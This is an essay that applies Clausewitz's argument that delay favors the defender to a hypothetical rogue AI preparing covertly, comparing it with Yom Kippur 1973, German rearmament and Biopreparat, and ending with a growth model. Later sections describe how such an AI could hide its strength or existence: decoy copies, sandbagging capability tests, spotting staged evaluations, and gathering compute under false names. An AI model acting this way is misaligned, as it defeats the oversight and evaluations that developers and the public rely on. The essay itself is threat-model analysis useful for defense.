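# Covert preparation and whether time the defender cannot observe still favors the defender

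## Clausewitz's benefit of waiting and what it assumes about the attacker

Covert preparation means gathering the means of attack while hiding one's existence, strength or intention. Military theory has long held that delay helps the defender. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz (1780–1831) gave the best-known version of this view in *On War* (1832). How much of this view still holds when the attacker is a rogue AI that grows stronger in secret while everyone else believes there is peace?

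A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues its own aims outside the control of its developer or operator. In Clausewitz's sense, an attacker must act to get something it wants but does not have, while a defender wants to keep what it has and waits for the attack. A rogue AI that seeks to take over infrastructure or institutions that humans now control is an attacker in this sense, and the defender is a loose collection of governments, AI developers, data-center operators and everyone else who would lose if it succeeded. The benefit of waiting is the advantage the defender gains when the decision (the battle or other event that settles the matter) comes later. Unused time is time in which the attacker neither attacks nor grows stronger.

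A rogue AI can also be the defender. If it wanted only to keep running on machines it had taken over, it would be defending them against the people trying to shut it down, and each day that nobody searched for it would help it. Attack and defense mix in ordinary war too, where an army can fight offensive battles inside a defensive campaign. The concern here, though, is an AI that hides now because it plans to attack later.

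### The argument in Book VI

Clausewitz sets out the argument in the first chapter of Book VI of *On War*. He finds only one feature that makes an action defensive: the defender awaits the blow and then parries it. This test applies at every scale, from a battalion awaiting a charge to a country awaiting an invasion. Both are still on the defensive when they shoot back. Defense in *On War* always includes counterblows, because a side that only endured would leave its enemy to wage the war alone.

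The object of defense is preservation. Clausewitz says that holding is easier than taking, provided that the two sides have equal means, and the first reason he gives is that time that passes unused counts for the defender. In J.J. Graham's older translation, which *Offence and Defence* reprints in part, the phrase is "all time which is not turned to any account". Whether the attacker holds off out of misjudgment, fear or laziness, the defender gains without having to do anything.

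Clausewitz compares the benefit of waiting to a lawsuit, citing the Latin proverb *beati sunt possidentes*, blessed are those in possession. A claimant who wants a house has to sue and win. The occupant keeps living there until then, and wins if the claimant never sues. Clausewitz also says the defender has an advantage of position, meaning help from the terrain. He treats this separately, as something peculiar to war, whereas the benefit of waiting follows from the nature of defense.

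Clausewitz bases his larger claim, that defense is the stronger form of war, on these two advantages. Defense has the weaker purpose, since conquest adds to a side's capacity to fight and preservation does not, so a defender should attack once it is strong enough. As evidence that defense is stronger, he notes that a general with two theaters of war practically never attacks with his weaker army and defends with his stronger one. This suggests that generals, whatever their temperament, believe a defender can manage with a weaker army.

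The historical example for the benefit of waiting is the Seven Years' War (1756–1763), in which Prussia under Frederick the Great fought Austria, Russia, France, Sweden and much of the Holy Roman Empire. According to *On War*, attackers' failures to act saved Prussia from disaster more than once. The chapter does not list the occasions, but Book VIII describes how Frederick came to depend on delay. After his invasion of Bohemia failed in 1757 and his move on the Moravian fortress of Olmütz failed in 1758, he concluded that attacking only widened the gap between his forces and the enemy's. From then on he held a compact position in Saxony and Silesia, fought only when he could not avoid it, and looked forward in his letters to winter quarters, when campaigning stopped. In 1761 he withdrew into a fortified camp at Bunzelwitz, and the Austrian and Russian armies facing it never attacked.

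Delay worked for Frederick because the coalition against him did not last. Empress Elizabeth of Russia died in January 1762, and her successor took Russia out of the war. Austria made peace the following year. According to Clausewitz, the Austrians saw that they could not outweigh Frederick on their own and that they would probably lose more territory if their efforts slackened.

Frederick knew who his enemies were, roughly how many men they had and, most of the time, where they stood. The coalition also gained little from the pauses. Its armies rested in winter as his did, and it broke up before it found a way to defeat him. In this example, the attackers wasted time and the defender could watch them do it, but those two circumstances need not occur together.

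### Does the defender have to see the attacker hesitate?

Clausewitz's book gives some support, though less than one might expect, to the view that he had in mind a defender who sees the attacker hesitate and profits from it. A reader who starts from Frederick's war could easily reach that view, which would leave a hidden attacker outside the theory.

In section 13 of the opening chapter of *On War*, Clausewitz asks why two armed enemies would ever stop fighting. The one possible motive he finds is that a side expects a better moment to act. But whatever improves one side's prospects harms the other's, so at first sight this motive can hold back only one of them. He imagines a state that has conquered a province and has no further demands. If the loser will be in better condition to fight in four weeks, it has good reason to wait, and the winner has equally good reason to attack at once.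 On this reasoning, war would never pause. Clausewitz then says the reasoning holds only if both sides have "complete insight" into each other's circumstances.

Clausewitz drops that condition because he has to explain why real wars consist largely of inaction. One explanation, in sections 16 and 17, is the strength of defense. A side that would do better to fight now than later may still be too weak to give up the defensive, so it waits. The other explanation, in section 18, is ignorance. A commander knows his own position fully but the enemy's only from uncertain reports, so he may believe the enemy has the initiative when he has it himself. Such mistakes can cause rash attacks as well as needless delays, but Clausewitz thinks they cause delays more often because people tend to overrate an opponent's strength.

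The benefit of waiting depends partly on the attacker's misjudgment and hardly at all on how well the defender observes the attacker. An attacker who overrates a fortress and stays in camp makes the first error on the Book VI list, and the defender inside benefits whether or not anyone there knows that an attack was being considered.

However, a government can overrate an opponent only if it knows the opponent exists. A government that has never heard of its enemy in effect assigns it a strength of zero. In a conflict with an undiscovered rogue AI, the bias that slows both sides in section 18 would therefore affect only the AI, which might still overrate its human opponents and wait longer than it had to. The humans would underrate the AI until they found it.

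Clausewitz assumes that an attacker who waits is wasting time. The reasons he lists for waiting are error, fear and indolence, and he does not consider an attacker that holds back because it will be twice as strong next year. By the logic of section 13, such a pause benefits the attacker, because it is the side that expects to improve. Later chapters confirm that he accepted this. In chapter 8 of Book VI, he writes that postponement serves the defender as long as the defender is gaining strength and the attacker is losing it. Once that process peaks, the defender no longer benefits from waiting and must act. In Book VIII, he imagines a small state that is in conflict with a much larger one and whose position will get worse every year. If the war is unavoidable, he advises the small state to attack before its position is at its worst.

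Clausewitz asked of each war which side could expect to gain more from delay, and had no general doctrine that time favors defenders. He advised a defender whose position is worsening to force a decision early. A defender can follow that advice only if it knows its position is worsening, and one that mistakes quiet for peace will see no reason to act.

Clausewitz worried little about attackers who arm in secret, because he thought armies could rarely do so. In Book III of *On War*, he describes surprise as a product of secrecy and speed that is easy to achieve in small matters. An army can march unnoticed for a day or two and gain a road or a position, but great results seldom follow, and surprise becomes harder as the intended effect grows. Preparing for a war usually takes several months. The attacker must set up depots and magazines (stores of food and ammunition) and march troops over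 long distances, and observers can soon guess the purpose, so one state rarely surprises another with a war.

In Chapter 28 of Book VI of *On War*, in the same translation, Clausewitz argues that the defender can use the time an attacker spends collecting the provisions, stores and equipment a large army needs before it can invade. The defender also needs less time to prepare, because states generally keep themselves readier for defense than for attack. In the wars Clausewitz knew, the defender could see the attacker's preparation and respond before it was complete. If the defender can't do both, the attacker's preparation time is no longer harmless.

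In *On War*, Clausewitz describes a similar imbalance on the battlefield. The attacker has to approach along roads where the defender can easily observe it, while the defender's position remains almost invisible until the decisive moment. The defender also has the inhabitants on its side. In the chapter on the means of defense, reprinted in the collection *Excerpts from On War*, Clausewitz points out that every patrol, sentry and officer on an errand asks local people for news, and that the army with close ties to them learns more. A covert rogue AI would reverse the imbalance, because the power stations, data centers and government offices it might want to control are in plain view, while it chooses when to show itself. Local people would also be much less likely to notice a rented server than a column of infantry on the road.

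In chapter 4 of Book VI of *On War*, Clausewitz says that at the scale of a whole theater of war, an army can usually hide a movement for at least a day, and a detachment can sometimes hide one for weeks. He also grants that strategic surprise has often ended a war at a stroke, but he says this depends on major and exceptional mistakes by the victim. His example of a wholly unexpected war is Frederick's 1740 invasion of Austrian-held Silesia. He excludes Saxony in 1756 and Russia in 1812 because, he says, those states had been too slow to finish their own preparations.

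The Silesian exception weakens Clausewitz's rule only slightly, because Frederick's army was publicly known in 1740 and he hid only what he meant to do with it. But Clausewitz supports the rule with only a handful of cases from European land war and an observation about the bulk of armies, and he does not count how often secret preparations succeeded. The rule is a sensible generalization about armies that need men, horses, bread and gunpowder. Whether it applies to a software opponent depends on whether that opponent needs anything comparably bulky.

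The old rule may also not transfer because Clausewitz assumed that opponents know each other. In section 6 of the opening chapter, he lists the conditions for war to reach its theoretical extreme. One is that war be a completely isolated act, which arises suddenly and has no connection with the previous history of the two states. He dismisses this condition in the next section, arguing that each opponent can judge what the other will do tomorrow from what it is and does today. An attack by an undiscovered rogue AI would come close to the case he dismissed, because the defender would have no history with the attacker from which to judge what it would do.

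In chapter 5 of Book VI, Clausewitz admits that a conqueror decides on war before the unsuspecting defender does and, by keeping his measures secret, may catch the defender unprepared. He adds that a conqueror always loves peace, since he would much rather march in without resistance. Clausewitz regards such surprise as foreign to war as it ought to be, but he still advises the weaker side, which has to defend itself, always to be armed. A defender who could count on seeing every attacker in good time would waste money by staying armed, so this advice is hard to reconcile with the idea that Clausewitz assumed the defender would see an attack coming.

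His premises are therefore narrower than the common reading suggests. Waiting benefits the defender if the attacker leaves the time unused. Clausewitz felt safe in assuming that most pauses were unused, or at least posed no threat, because preparation large enough to matter is visible. Observation lets the defender check whether the attacker is using the time and respond if so, but it does not create the benefit.

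Clausewitz wrote about war, which for him begins with resistance. A period in which a rogue AI hides and nobody resists it therefore lies outside his subject, and he does not explicitly extend the benefit of waiting to it. That is a fair objection to this conclusion, but the reasons behind the benefit concern holding, strengthening and exhaustion, none of which depends on a declaration of war.

### Three sources of the benefit of waiting

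Clausewitz gives several reasons for thinking that time favors the defender, and some depend more than others on the defender being able to observe the attacker.

**Possession continues.** While the attacker waits, the defender keeps what it has. This is the plain sense of the Latin proverb, and it holds even if the defender does not know that an attacker exists. A decade of ordinary life before an attack is worth having even if the attack then succeeds. But possession does not by itself change who would win, and a country can hold a province for ten years and be easier to conquer at the end than at the start. Nor does the delay necessarily hurt the attacker. In Book VIII, Clausewitz counts every moment lost without good reason against the side with the positive aim. That is true of a king who wants his province this season, but an AI with no deadline and a good reason to wait gives up much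 less.

The defender can improve its position while it waits, but only some measures can be taken without information about the attacker. Clausewitz draws this distinction in chapter 28 of Book VI. Fortresses, great arsenals and the peacetime army are general measures, prepared before any particular attack and without knowing who is coming. Other measures have to wait for information. For example, the defender must find out which road the enemy's main force is taking before it can march against that force. A third kind of preparation, between these two, relies on inference. Some targets are worth more to an attacker than others, and Clausewitz tells a defender who knows nothing of the enemy's intentions to base its dispositions on the most valuable one. An attacker who avoids the defended target gives up part of what it came for.

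The same distinction applies to defense against a rogue AI. A company that repairs flaws in its software, or a grid operator that installs manual controls, protects itself against intruders it doesn't know about. But somebody has to find a particular AI before anyone can shut it out of the machines it occupies or build a countermeasure against its methods. An operator can also protect the systems that any power-seeking intruder would want most, which corresponds to Clausewitz's inference from the target. This inference will be less certain than a general's, because a general knows that armies want capitals and fortresses, while nobody can be sure in advance what an unfamiliar AI wants.

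A known threat also gives the defender a motive to improve. According to Clausewitz, each side in a real war fits its efforts to what it knows of the other's, so a small demand meets little resistance, and small preparations on one side call for small preparations on the other. This rule works fairly well between states that watch each other. A defender that applies it to an opponent it cannot observe will see no preparations and make none, so it will spend the time it has to improve on something else.

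The same holds for allies. Clausewitz counts states with a stake in the defender's survival among its resources, and he believes that the European powers tended to act together against changes that threatened the balance between them. In Book VIII he adds that delay usually helps the losing side because envy and anxiety bring it friends and loosen the coalition against it. But powers combine against a conqueror because they can see its gains, so a rogue AI that has visibly gained nothing gives them little reason to do so.

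The attacker may be able to use some of the defender's improvements. Clausewitz remarks in Book VIII that an advancing army feeds itself partly from the depots it captures. A rogue AI inside the defender's networks could similarly use the defender's resources without having to advance, including faster chips or better software installed there for ordinary business. The defender's improvements count toward the benefit of waiting only to the extent that the attacker cannot use them.

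**The attacker wears down.** By Clausewitz's figures, Napoleon crossed the Niemen into Russia on June 24, 1812, with 301,000 men in his main force. He had detached 13,500 of them by August 15, so he should have had 287,500 at Smolensk, but he had 182,000. Clausewitz estimated that at most 10,000 had fallen in battle. Sickness and straggling had removed the other 95,000 or so in 52 days, over an advance of about 350 miles. By the time the army reached Moscow, its losses had risen to 198,000.

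Exhaustion of this kind does not depend on the defender observing it. The French soldiers would have fallen sick on the Smolensk road even if no Russian had been counting them. But the case is limited as evidence about waiting, for two reasons. The first is that Napoleon's army wore down because it was marching through hostile country, not because time was passing. The Russians also wore down on the march. They set out in pursuit from the Kaluga area with 120,000 men and arrived at Vilna with 30,000. An attacker that prepares quietly on its own ground does not suffer these marching losses.

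The benefit of waiting also depends on the defender's army, even when that army does not fight. In chapter 8 of Book VI, Clausewitz argues that a starving invader turns back because the defender's army stands between it and the food. Without that army in the way, the invader would soon find supplies. Much of the exhaustion that seems to come from time alone therefore comes from pressure, and a defender can put pressure only on an enemy it knows about.

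Even if the defender saw nothing, a hidden rogue AI would still face some expenses and risks that build up over time without anyone deliberately imposing them. It would need machines to run on, and owners replace, wipe or switch off their machines for their own reasons. It would have to pay for computing time or steal it, and each further day in hiding would add to the chance that somebody found it by accident. Clausewitz's figures from 1812 do not settle whether these expenses and risks outweigh what the AI gains in the meantime.

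Of the three sources of benefit from waiting, possession still helps the defender fully when the defender cannot observe the attacker, as does any exhaustion of the attacker that does not depend on the defender's pressure. The defender can also still make general improvements, if it bothers to. But it cannot make improvements in response to this particular attacker, which in a serious war are most of the improvements it would make.

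### Used and unused time, seen and unseen

Whether the attacker uses the time and whether the defender sees the attacker are separate matters, and together they give four cases.

| | The defender sees the attacker | The defender does not see the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| **The attacker leaves the time unused** | The Austrian and Russian armies stand before Frederick's camp at Bunzelwitz in 1761 and do not attack. Waiting helps the defender. | A rogue AI sits idle on a forgotten server while the people around it repair their software and replace old machines. Waiting still helps the defender. |
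| **The attacker uses the time** | Napoleon gathers his army for the invasion of Russia in 1812. Waiting helps whichever side prepares faster. | A rogue AI acquires more computing power under false names, year after year. Waiting helps the attacker, unless it grows more slowly than the defender's general protection or somebody finds it first. |

Clausewitz's principle belongs in the top row, and it holds in both cells. An idle attacker loses by waiting even if nobody sees it. The forgotten AI gains nothing from its secrecy, because it can no longer use any flaw that someone repairs for unrelated reasons, and the next hardware replacement may delete it.

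In the bottom left cell, neither side is certain to benefit from time. Clausewitz expected the defender to do well there because it can see the attacker's depots filling and needs less time to respond. But he judged that Russia in 1812 had failed to complete its preparations. It had the opportunity to prepare because it could see the attacker, but it lacked the energy to finish.

The bottom right cell is the one Clausewitz's premises exclude. In it, the attacker grows stronger, the defender has only its general measures to counter that growth, and the outcome depends on how fast each side gains and how likely discovery is in any given year. The defender cannot tell this cell from the one above it. In both it sees no attacker and no preparations, so it doesn't know whether the attacker has wasted a quiet year or used it well.

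## What can be hidden: existence, strength or intention

A defender that expects no attack may still know a good deal about the attacker, because covert preparation seldom hides everything. If the attacker hides only its intention, the defender knows it exists and can roughly count its forces, but does not know that it means to attack, or when. If the attacker hides its strength, the defender knows it has a rival, perhaps a hostile one, but not what the rival could do. If the attacker hides its existence, it also hides its strength and intention, because the defender does not know it has an opponent at all.

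Each kind of concealment removes a different part of the benefit of waiting. A defender that misjudges only the attacker's intention can keep strengthening itself against a known army, but it loses the last stage of preparation, when it would call up reserves and move troops to battle positions. These steps are expensive and hard to sustain, so a government delays them until it expects an attack.

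When a rival hides its strength, the defender has reason to prepare but cannot tell how much. If the defender underestimates its rival, it will prepare too little and may not notice when waiting starts to hurt it.

Hidden existence removes the motive as well, and leaves the defender only those benefits of waiting that require no knowledge of an opponent.

States have often hidden their intentions or their strength, but they cannot hide their existence. The closest they have come is hiding an entire weapons program.

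### Hidden intention: Egypt and Syria before October 1973

On Yom Kippur, October 6, 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel along the Suez Canal and on the Golan Heights. Israel had watched both armies gather. The official inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974), found that the deployment was unprecedented in size and in its orientation toward the fronts, and that military intelligence had received numerous warnings in the days before the attack. Israeli intelligence analysts had explained the Syrian deployment as defensive and the Egyptian one as an exercise.

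They did so because they believed in what Israelis called "the conception", which was that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyze the main airfields, and that Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt. As long as Egypt lacked the aircraft, they did not treat tanks at the front, however many, as evidence of war. The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission* quotes an October 2 assessment that shows the effect. The assessment opened with information that Syria would launch a major attack to take the Golan Heights, following a plan its army had practiced all year. It then discounted the danger on the ground that the Syrians knew they were too weak, especially in the air, to succeed alone.

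Earlier exercises had also changed what analysts considered normal. Egypt had held large drills in 1971, 1972 and May 1973. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, told the commission that an officer who sees such a massing of troops for the fourth time takes it for a drill, according to The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*.

Three massings that turned out to be drills are weak evidence that a fourth is also a drill. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a probability from a few cases, gives an event that has not happened on three occasions a (0 + 1)/(3 + 2), or one in five, chance of happening on the next. The formula assumes that the analyst knows nothing else, but Israeli analysts knew of several reasons for alarm. In their October 5 summary, they still called the probability of war low and even "lower than low".

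Egypt hid its decision from most of its own army. The Israeli general Shmuel Gonen told the commission that more than 93 percent of Egyptian officers did not know of the attack two days before it began. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War*, the figure apparently came from prisoners. If the figure is roughly right, observers would have learned little from watching those officers closely, because the officers themselves believed they were on an exercise.

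New intelligence revealed the intention at about 4:30 a.m. on the day of the attack. Zeira expected the war to begin at 6 p.m., but it began at 2 p.m., so Israel had about nine and a half hours of warning. Its response time, the time a defender needs to act effectively after noticing a threat, was longer than that. The army had to call up its reserves in haste and outside its normal procedures.

Zeira had promised the army that it would always have enough warning for an orderly call-up. The Agranat Commission found no grounds for such an absolute promise, but the army had based its defense plans on it. As a result, the army had neglected a precaution that did not depend on warning: a detailed plan for holding both fronts with its regular forces alone. The commission thought the chief of staff should have recommended a partial mobilization at the start of the week, to keep Israeli forces in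 proportion to the enemy's, and a large one by the morning of October 5, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear. This would have tied mobilization to the enemy's strength, which Israel could see, rather than to its intentions.

Egypt and Syria used the time before the attack better than Israel did. They had planned and trained for years, and they moved whole armies into position while Israel's reserves stayed at home. But hiding their intention to attack gained them only a head start. Israel mobilized faster than ever and stopped the invasion, though with heavy casualties, because it had built a large reserve army to defend against neighbors it knew were hostile.

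In *Surprise Attack*, Richard Betts draws on Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and three Arab-Israeli conflicts to argue that political leaders disbelieve the warnings their intelligence services give them. October 1973 supports only part of this thesis, because the warnings existed but much of the disbelief lay inside military intelligence. At least four senior intelligence officers had urged greater preparations, and their superiors ignored them. The commission put the main responsibility on Zeira and his head of research, and found that the defense minister had acted reasonably on the advice he received. Disbelief at any point between the observer and the person who gives the order is enough to make a warning useless.

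A 2024 paper from the Israeli research institute INSS describes an unbroken string of successful surprises at the start of twentieth-century wars. It treats the biases of particular people as a doubtful explanation for an outcome that never varied. One explanation it cites from the scholarly literature is that wars are rare and periods of calm are long, so an analyst who predicts calm is nearly always right. The string may make surprise look more reliable than it is, though, because it leaves out cases in which the defender read the signs and mobilized, and the attacker then called off the attack.

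Even so, 1973 shows that observation without correct interpretation gives no warning. Israel could see the attacker and still did not respond in time.

### Hidden strength: German rearmament from 1919 to 1935

The Treaty of Versailles, which the victors imposed on Germany after the First World War, limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines, military aircraft and chemical weapons. The French assumed that Germany would want revenge, whoever governed it, but Germany hid how much military capacity it had kept and how fast it was developing more.

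The Allied inspection regime in Germany was unusually strict. Inspectors could go anywhere in the country at any time, and the Germans had no right to refuse. *From Versailles to Baghdad* (Tanner, 1992) reports 33,381 inspections between September 1919 and February 1927. The inspectors paid informers up to 2.5 percent of the value of any hidden arms they helped to find, and claimed to have received 20 million denunciations. After a five-month general inspection, they judged that Germany had complied with the disarmament terms in 95 percent of cases.

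That figure covers only what the inspectors could check. They started after Germany had disbanded much of its army and disposed of weapons without Allied control, so they never established how many weapons Germany originally had. Their right of access also ended at the German border.

German officials and businessmen exploited both weaknesses. *Long Term Deception* (Gordon, 2018) describes how the aircraft manufacturer Anthony Fokker moved 120 fighters and 400 engines to the Netherlands by train, leaving a few airframes for the inspectors to find so they would not suspect a removal. The German defense ministry ran a liaison office that was supposed to help the inspectors but obstructed them. The ministry also asked parliament for more money than it needed for items such as parts and labor, and spent the surplus on secret programs.

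Germany did its most important covert work in the Soviet Union. *Sowing the Wind*, by the historian Ian Johnson in War on the Rocks, describes four secret bases there. At Lipetsk, about 500 kilometers southeast of Moscow, nearly 1,000 German pilots, observers, mechanics and engineers lived over the life of the base, and all seven German aircraft manufacturers sent prototypes for testing. German officers left the army on paper while they trained there. At Kazan, engineers from Krupp, Daimler and M.A.N. tested the designs that led to the Panzer I through IV, which made up most of the tanks Germany built for World War II. Podosinki and Tomka were used for chemical weapons work.

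In December 1926 a business quarrel exposed part of this. The owner of the aircraft firm Junkers, who had lost heavily on a factory near Moscow, passed details of the German program to members of the German parliament. The *Manchester Guardian* published the story on December 3, and the German government fell after a vote of no confidence. The Allies still let the inspectors' mandate end on February 1, 1927. In their final report, the inspectors wrote that "Germany has never disarmed, has never had the intention of disarming". Lipetsk expanded after the inspectors left.

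The Allies therefore knew in 1927 that Germany was cheating, though not on what scale. Johnson blames their failure to act on a lack of political will, since British leaders tended to sympathize with Germany, and France could not act alone. Tanner cites a British member of the inspection commission who believed that the Allies withdrew the inspectors to secure the Locarno Pact, the 1925 agreement that eased relations with Germany. Strength is also easier to hide when the people who might find it do not want to. The strategist Roberta Wohlstetter, whom Gordon cites, argues that Britain's estimates of German air strength were low because higher ones would have called for action that officials did not want to take.

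In March 1935 Hitler announced that Germany had an air force and would bring back conscription. This ended about 16 years of concealment, but Germany then began to exaggerate its strength. The air force repainted transport planes to look like new bombers and flew them in mass displays, alongside fighters that did not yet have suitable weapons. It gave the American aviator Charles Lindbergh tours of its factories, and he told Allied officials that fighting Germany would be foolhardy. Britain's prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, took this assessment to the Munich conference in 1938. Concealment and exaggeration both encouraged the defenders to wait, because action seemed unnecessary while they underrated German strength and too dangerous once they overrated it.

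Germany used the interval better than its former enemies, but historians disagree about how much its hidden work contributed. Johnson holds that Hitler could not have launched his wars without the technical results of the work in the Soviet Union. Tanner thinks historians have exaggerated the secretly trained army. Even if Germany had mobilized every illegally trained man, that army would have been smaller than France's active forces alone, and it had no heavy weapons. He considers the illegal research, development and testing more serious.

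The two views are consistent if the hidden years mainly produced designs and specialists. An observer who had correctly counted every German aircraft in 1930 would still have underrated the threat, because a few hundred trained pilots and a tested prototype add little to an army's current strength but shorten the time it needs to expand once it stops hiding.

### A hidden program: Biopreparat after 1972

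In 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It did not allow for inspections, as *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases* notes. The United States had given up its offensive program in 1969, and at about the same time the Soviet leadership decided to build a much larger one.

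*Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) describes the scale of the Soviet biological weapons program. In 1973 and 1974 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian biotechnology and pharmaceutical enterprise. It came to run 52 sites and at its height probably employed at least 50,000 people, in addition to some 15,000 in the defense ministry's own facilities. Genuine civilian work never made up much more than 15 percent of the activity at any site. At least nine sites could each produce hundreds of tons of agents such as plague, anthrax and smallpox.

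Secrecy also applied inside the Soviet program. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearances to learn how the leadership made its decisions, though they heard part of the story from military scientists in relaxed moments.

The program was nearly exposed in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 68 people in the city of Sverdlovsk after maintenance workers at a military plant failed to replace a vent filter. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, trace how slowly the news traveled. A Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt carried the first brief report in October 1979. As more reports followed, American analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around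 a military installation called Compound 19. The United States had collected this evidence during the outbreak, but nobody had recognized its significance.

Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which was plausible because anthrax occurs naturally in the region. The American government rejected this explanation. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, whom the CIA had asked to examine the evidence, doubted the official American account. The analysts supposed that people had also eaten infected meat, but the intelligence reports did not mention the intestinal anthrax he would have expected in that case. An American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk had noticed nothing unusual. Other scientists pointed out that the leak might have come from defensive research, which the convention allowed. In 1989 Meselson told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

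Meselson changed his mind after visiting the city in 1992 and 1993. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) reports that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind from the military facility, and that animals had died farther along the same line. This settled the source of the anthrax but not its purpose. Meselson estimated that at most a gram was released, which was still compatible with defensive work, while American weapons experts thought it must have been pounds.

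The West learned far more from people inside the program than from the outbreak. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) uses Kremlin documents to show what followed. The British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow in May 1990. Soviet officials decided to continue the concealment, and the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart that the country had no biological weapons. British and American experts made their first visits in January 1991 and left more suspicious than when they arrived. In 1992 a second senior official, Kanatjan Alibekov, defected, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation.

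The detection delay, the time from the start of hidden activity until the defender notices it, depends on what counts as noticing. Biopreparat was five or six years old when the first reports about Sverdlovsk appeared, and 15 or 16 years old when Pasechnik described it from within. In between, the American government accused the Soviet Union of running a large biological weapons program but understated its scale.

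The Soviet Union used the interval far better than the West did in this one field, biological weapons. Davis recounts that Western governments closed intelligence desks, cut budgets and let knowledgeable staff retire. In 1979 a senior British official called the biological threat nebulous. Yet *The History of Anthrax Weaponization in the Soviet Union* reports that Soviet leaders never used these weapons in war, and the Soviet state collapsed for other reasons. The West gained from waiting despite its ignorance, because its rival weakened first.

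### What a known rival prompts

In all three cases the defender knew whom to worry about, which gave it some protection even where its information was poor. France never treated inspections as a substitute for a large standing army. The United States could go back to images of Sverdlovsk because it was already photographing Soviet military sites. Western governments that knew nothing of Biopreparat still had nuclear forces to deter a Soviet attack of any kind.

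This kind of general vigilance can leave a large gap, because a government guards mostly against the weapons it expects a known rival to use. Davis uses the term "nuclear blindness" for Western governments' belief that only the size of the explosion mattered, which drew attention away from biological weapons.

Vigilance can also produce false alarms. Soviet leaders did not believe that the United States had given up its biological weapons. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that an American disinformation campaign in the late 1960s had falsely implied a secret program and may have strengthened this suspicion. The Soviet Union was thus partly racing against a program that did not exist. In other conflicts, such suspicion can lead to preventive war based on mistaken evidence. Still, an overly suspicious state will at least look for evidence and maintain its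 defenses.

### Which kinds of concealment a rogue AI could achieve

An AI system in ordinary use could hide its intention much as Egypt did, even though its operator would know it existed, record its work and control the machines it ran on. A long record of reliable service would be accurate evidence about the past, as Egypt's drills were, but weak evidence about how the AI would act on an occasion it chose itself. Unlike Israel, the operator could run the same system many times in staged situations to see how it behaves. This helps only if the system cannot tell a staged situation from a real one.

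A rogue AI could also hide its strength, even after being discovered. If investigators found a copy running on a rented server and deleted it, they still would not know whether it was the only one. An AI that wanted to mislead them could leave a copy in an obvious place, as Fokker left his airframes. It could also deliberately underperform on tests of its abilities. Germany's prototypes also suggest that what the AI had learned to do might matter more than the machines it held when investigators counted them.

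None of these states could conceal its own existence. Israel knew which borders to watch, and the British and American ambassadors knew where to deliver their protest. Analysts took the trucks at Compound 19 seriously because they already suspected that the Soviets had a biological weapons facility in Sverdlovsk. Without that suspicion, the deaths there would have looked like another outbreak of a local cattle disease.

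People who noticed traces of an undiscovered rogue AI would not have one in mind as a suspect. A company that found stolen computing time or a payment it could not explain would naturally look for a criminal, a dishonest employee or a foreign intelligence service. Detection would have succeeded, but attribution, which means establishing who or what is behind the activity, could still fail. Being wary of rogue AI in general gives people some reason to take precautions before they know of a particular one, but it does not tell them how much precaution is enough. A merely possible opponent also attracts less money and attention than known rivals with armies.

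A strong counterargument is that the states that kept secrets for 15 years had advantages a rogue AI would lack. The Soviet Union closed Sverdlovsk to foreigners and for years refused to let investigators in. Germany used a friendly state's territory once inspectors could move freely in its own. A rogue AI would run on machines owned by other people, who could inspect them or switch them off without anyone's permission. States also had laws against disclosure and many people who believed in the work. Zilinskas notes that the military officers who ran the Soviet program have never spoken of it except to deny that it existed or that it was offensive. Public knowledge of the program comes from its civilian side, where control was weaker. An AI could not prosecute a helper who talked, and it could hardly appeal to anyone's patriotism.

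Gordon adds that a long deception needs money, many participants and a coordinating body, each of which gives an analyst something to find. Germany set up a central bureau for rearmament in 1934, and Iraq later had similar bodies for its undeclared nuclear program.

These requirements arise partly because states work through people. Junkers and Pasechnik gave away secrets because they had grievances or consciences of their own and somewhere to take them. If a rogue AI used copies of itself instead of human staff, and the copies all shared the same aim, there might be nobody to defect and no office to discover. It would then avoid exposure by defectors, which did most to uncover Biopreparat, but the owners of its machines could still discover it by accident. An AI that needed people to sign leases, move money or handle equipment would face both risks, and it would have no secrecy law to keep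 those people quiet.

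## When unseen time favors the attacker: a model with numbers

A hidden attacker that uses its time to prepare gains from a long peace only if it grows faster than the defender and nobody finds it first. The small model below puts numbers on these two conditions. The numbers are invented for illustration and don't measure any real AI system or government.

### Catching up

Suppose a single number measures each side's strength in whatever would decide the contest, such as computing power or money. The attacker's strength at time t is A(t) = A(0)e^(at), where a is its growth rate. The defender's is B(t) = B(0)e^(bt), where b is its growth rate. The defender starts R times as strong as the attacker, so B(0) = R × A(0).

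The attacker catches up when e^(at) = R × e^(bt). Taking logarithms of both sides gives at = ln(R) + bt, so the time it needs is

T = ln(R) / (a − b).

If a is no larger than b, the attacker never catches up. Each further month of peace leaves the defender at least as far ahead as before, whether or not it can see the attacker's preparations, so Clausewitz's claim still holds.

Now suppose the defender starts 1,000 times stronger, but the attacker's strength doubles every two months and the defender's every six. Dividing ln(2), about 0.693, by each doubling time gives monthly growth rates of 0.347 for the attacker and 0.116 for the defender. The attacker catches up after about 30 months, which is ln(1,000), or 6.91, divided by the 0.231 difference between the growth rates. Counting doublings gives the same result. The attacker gains half a doubling a month and the defender a sixth, so the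 defender's lead halves every three months, and a thousandfold lead disappears after just under ten halvings.

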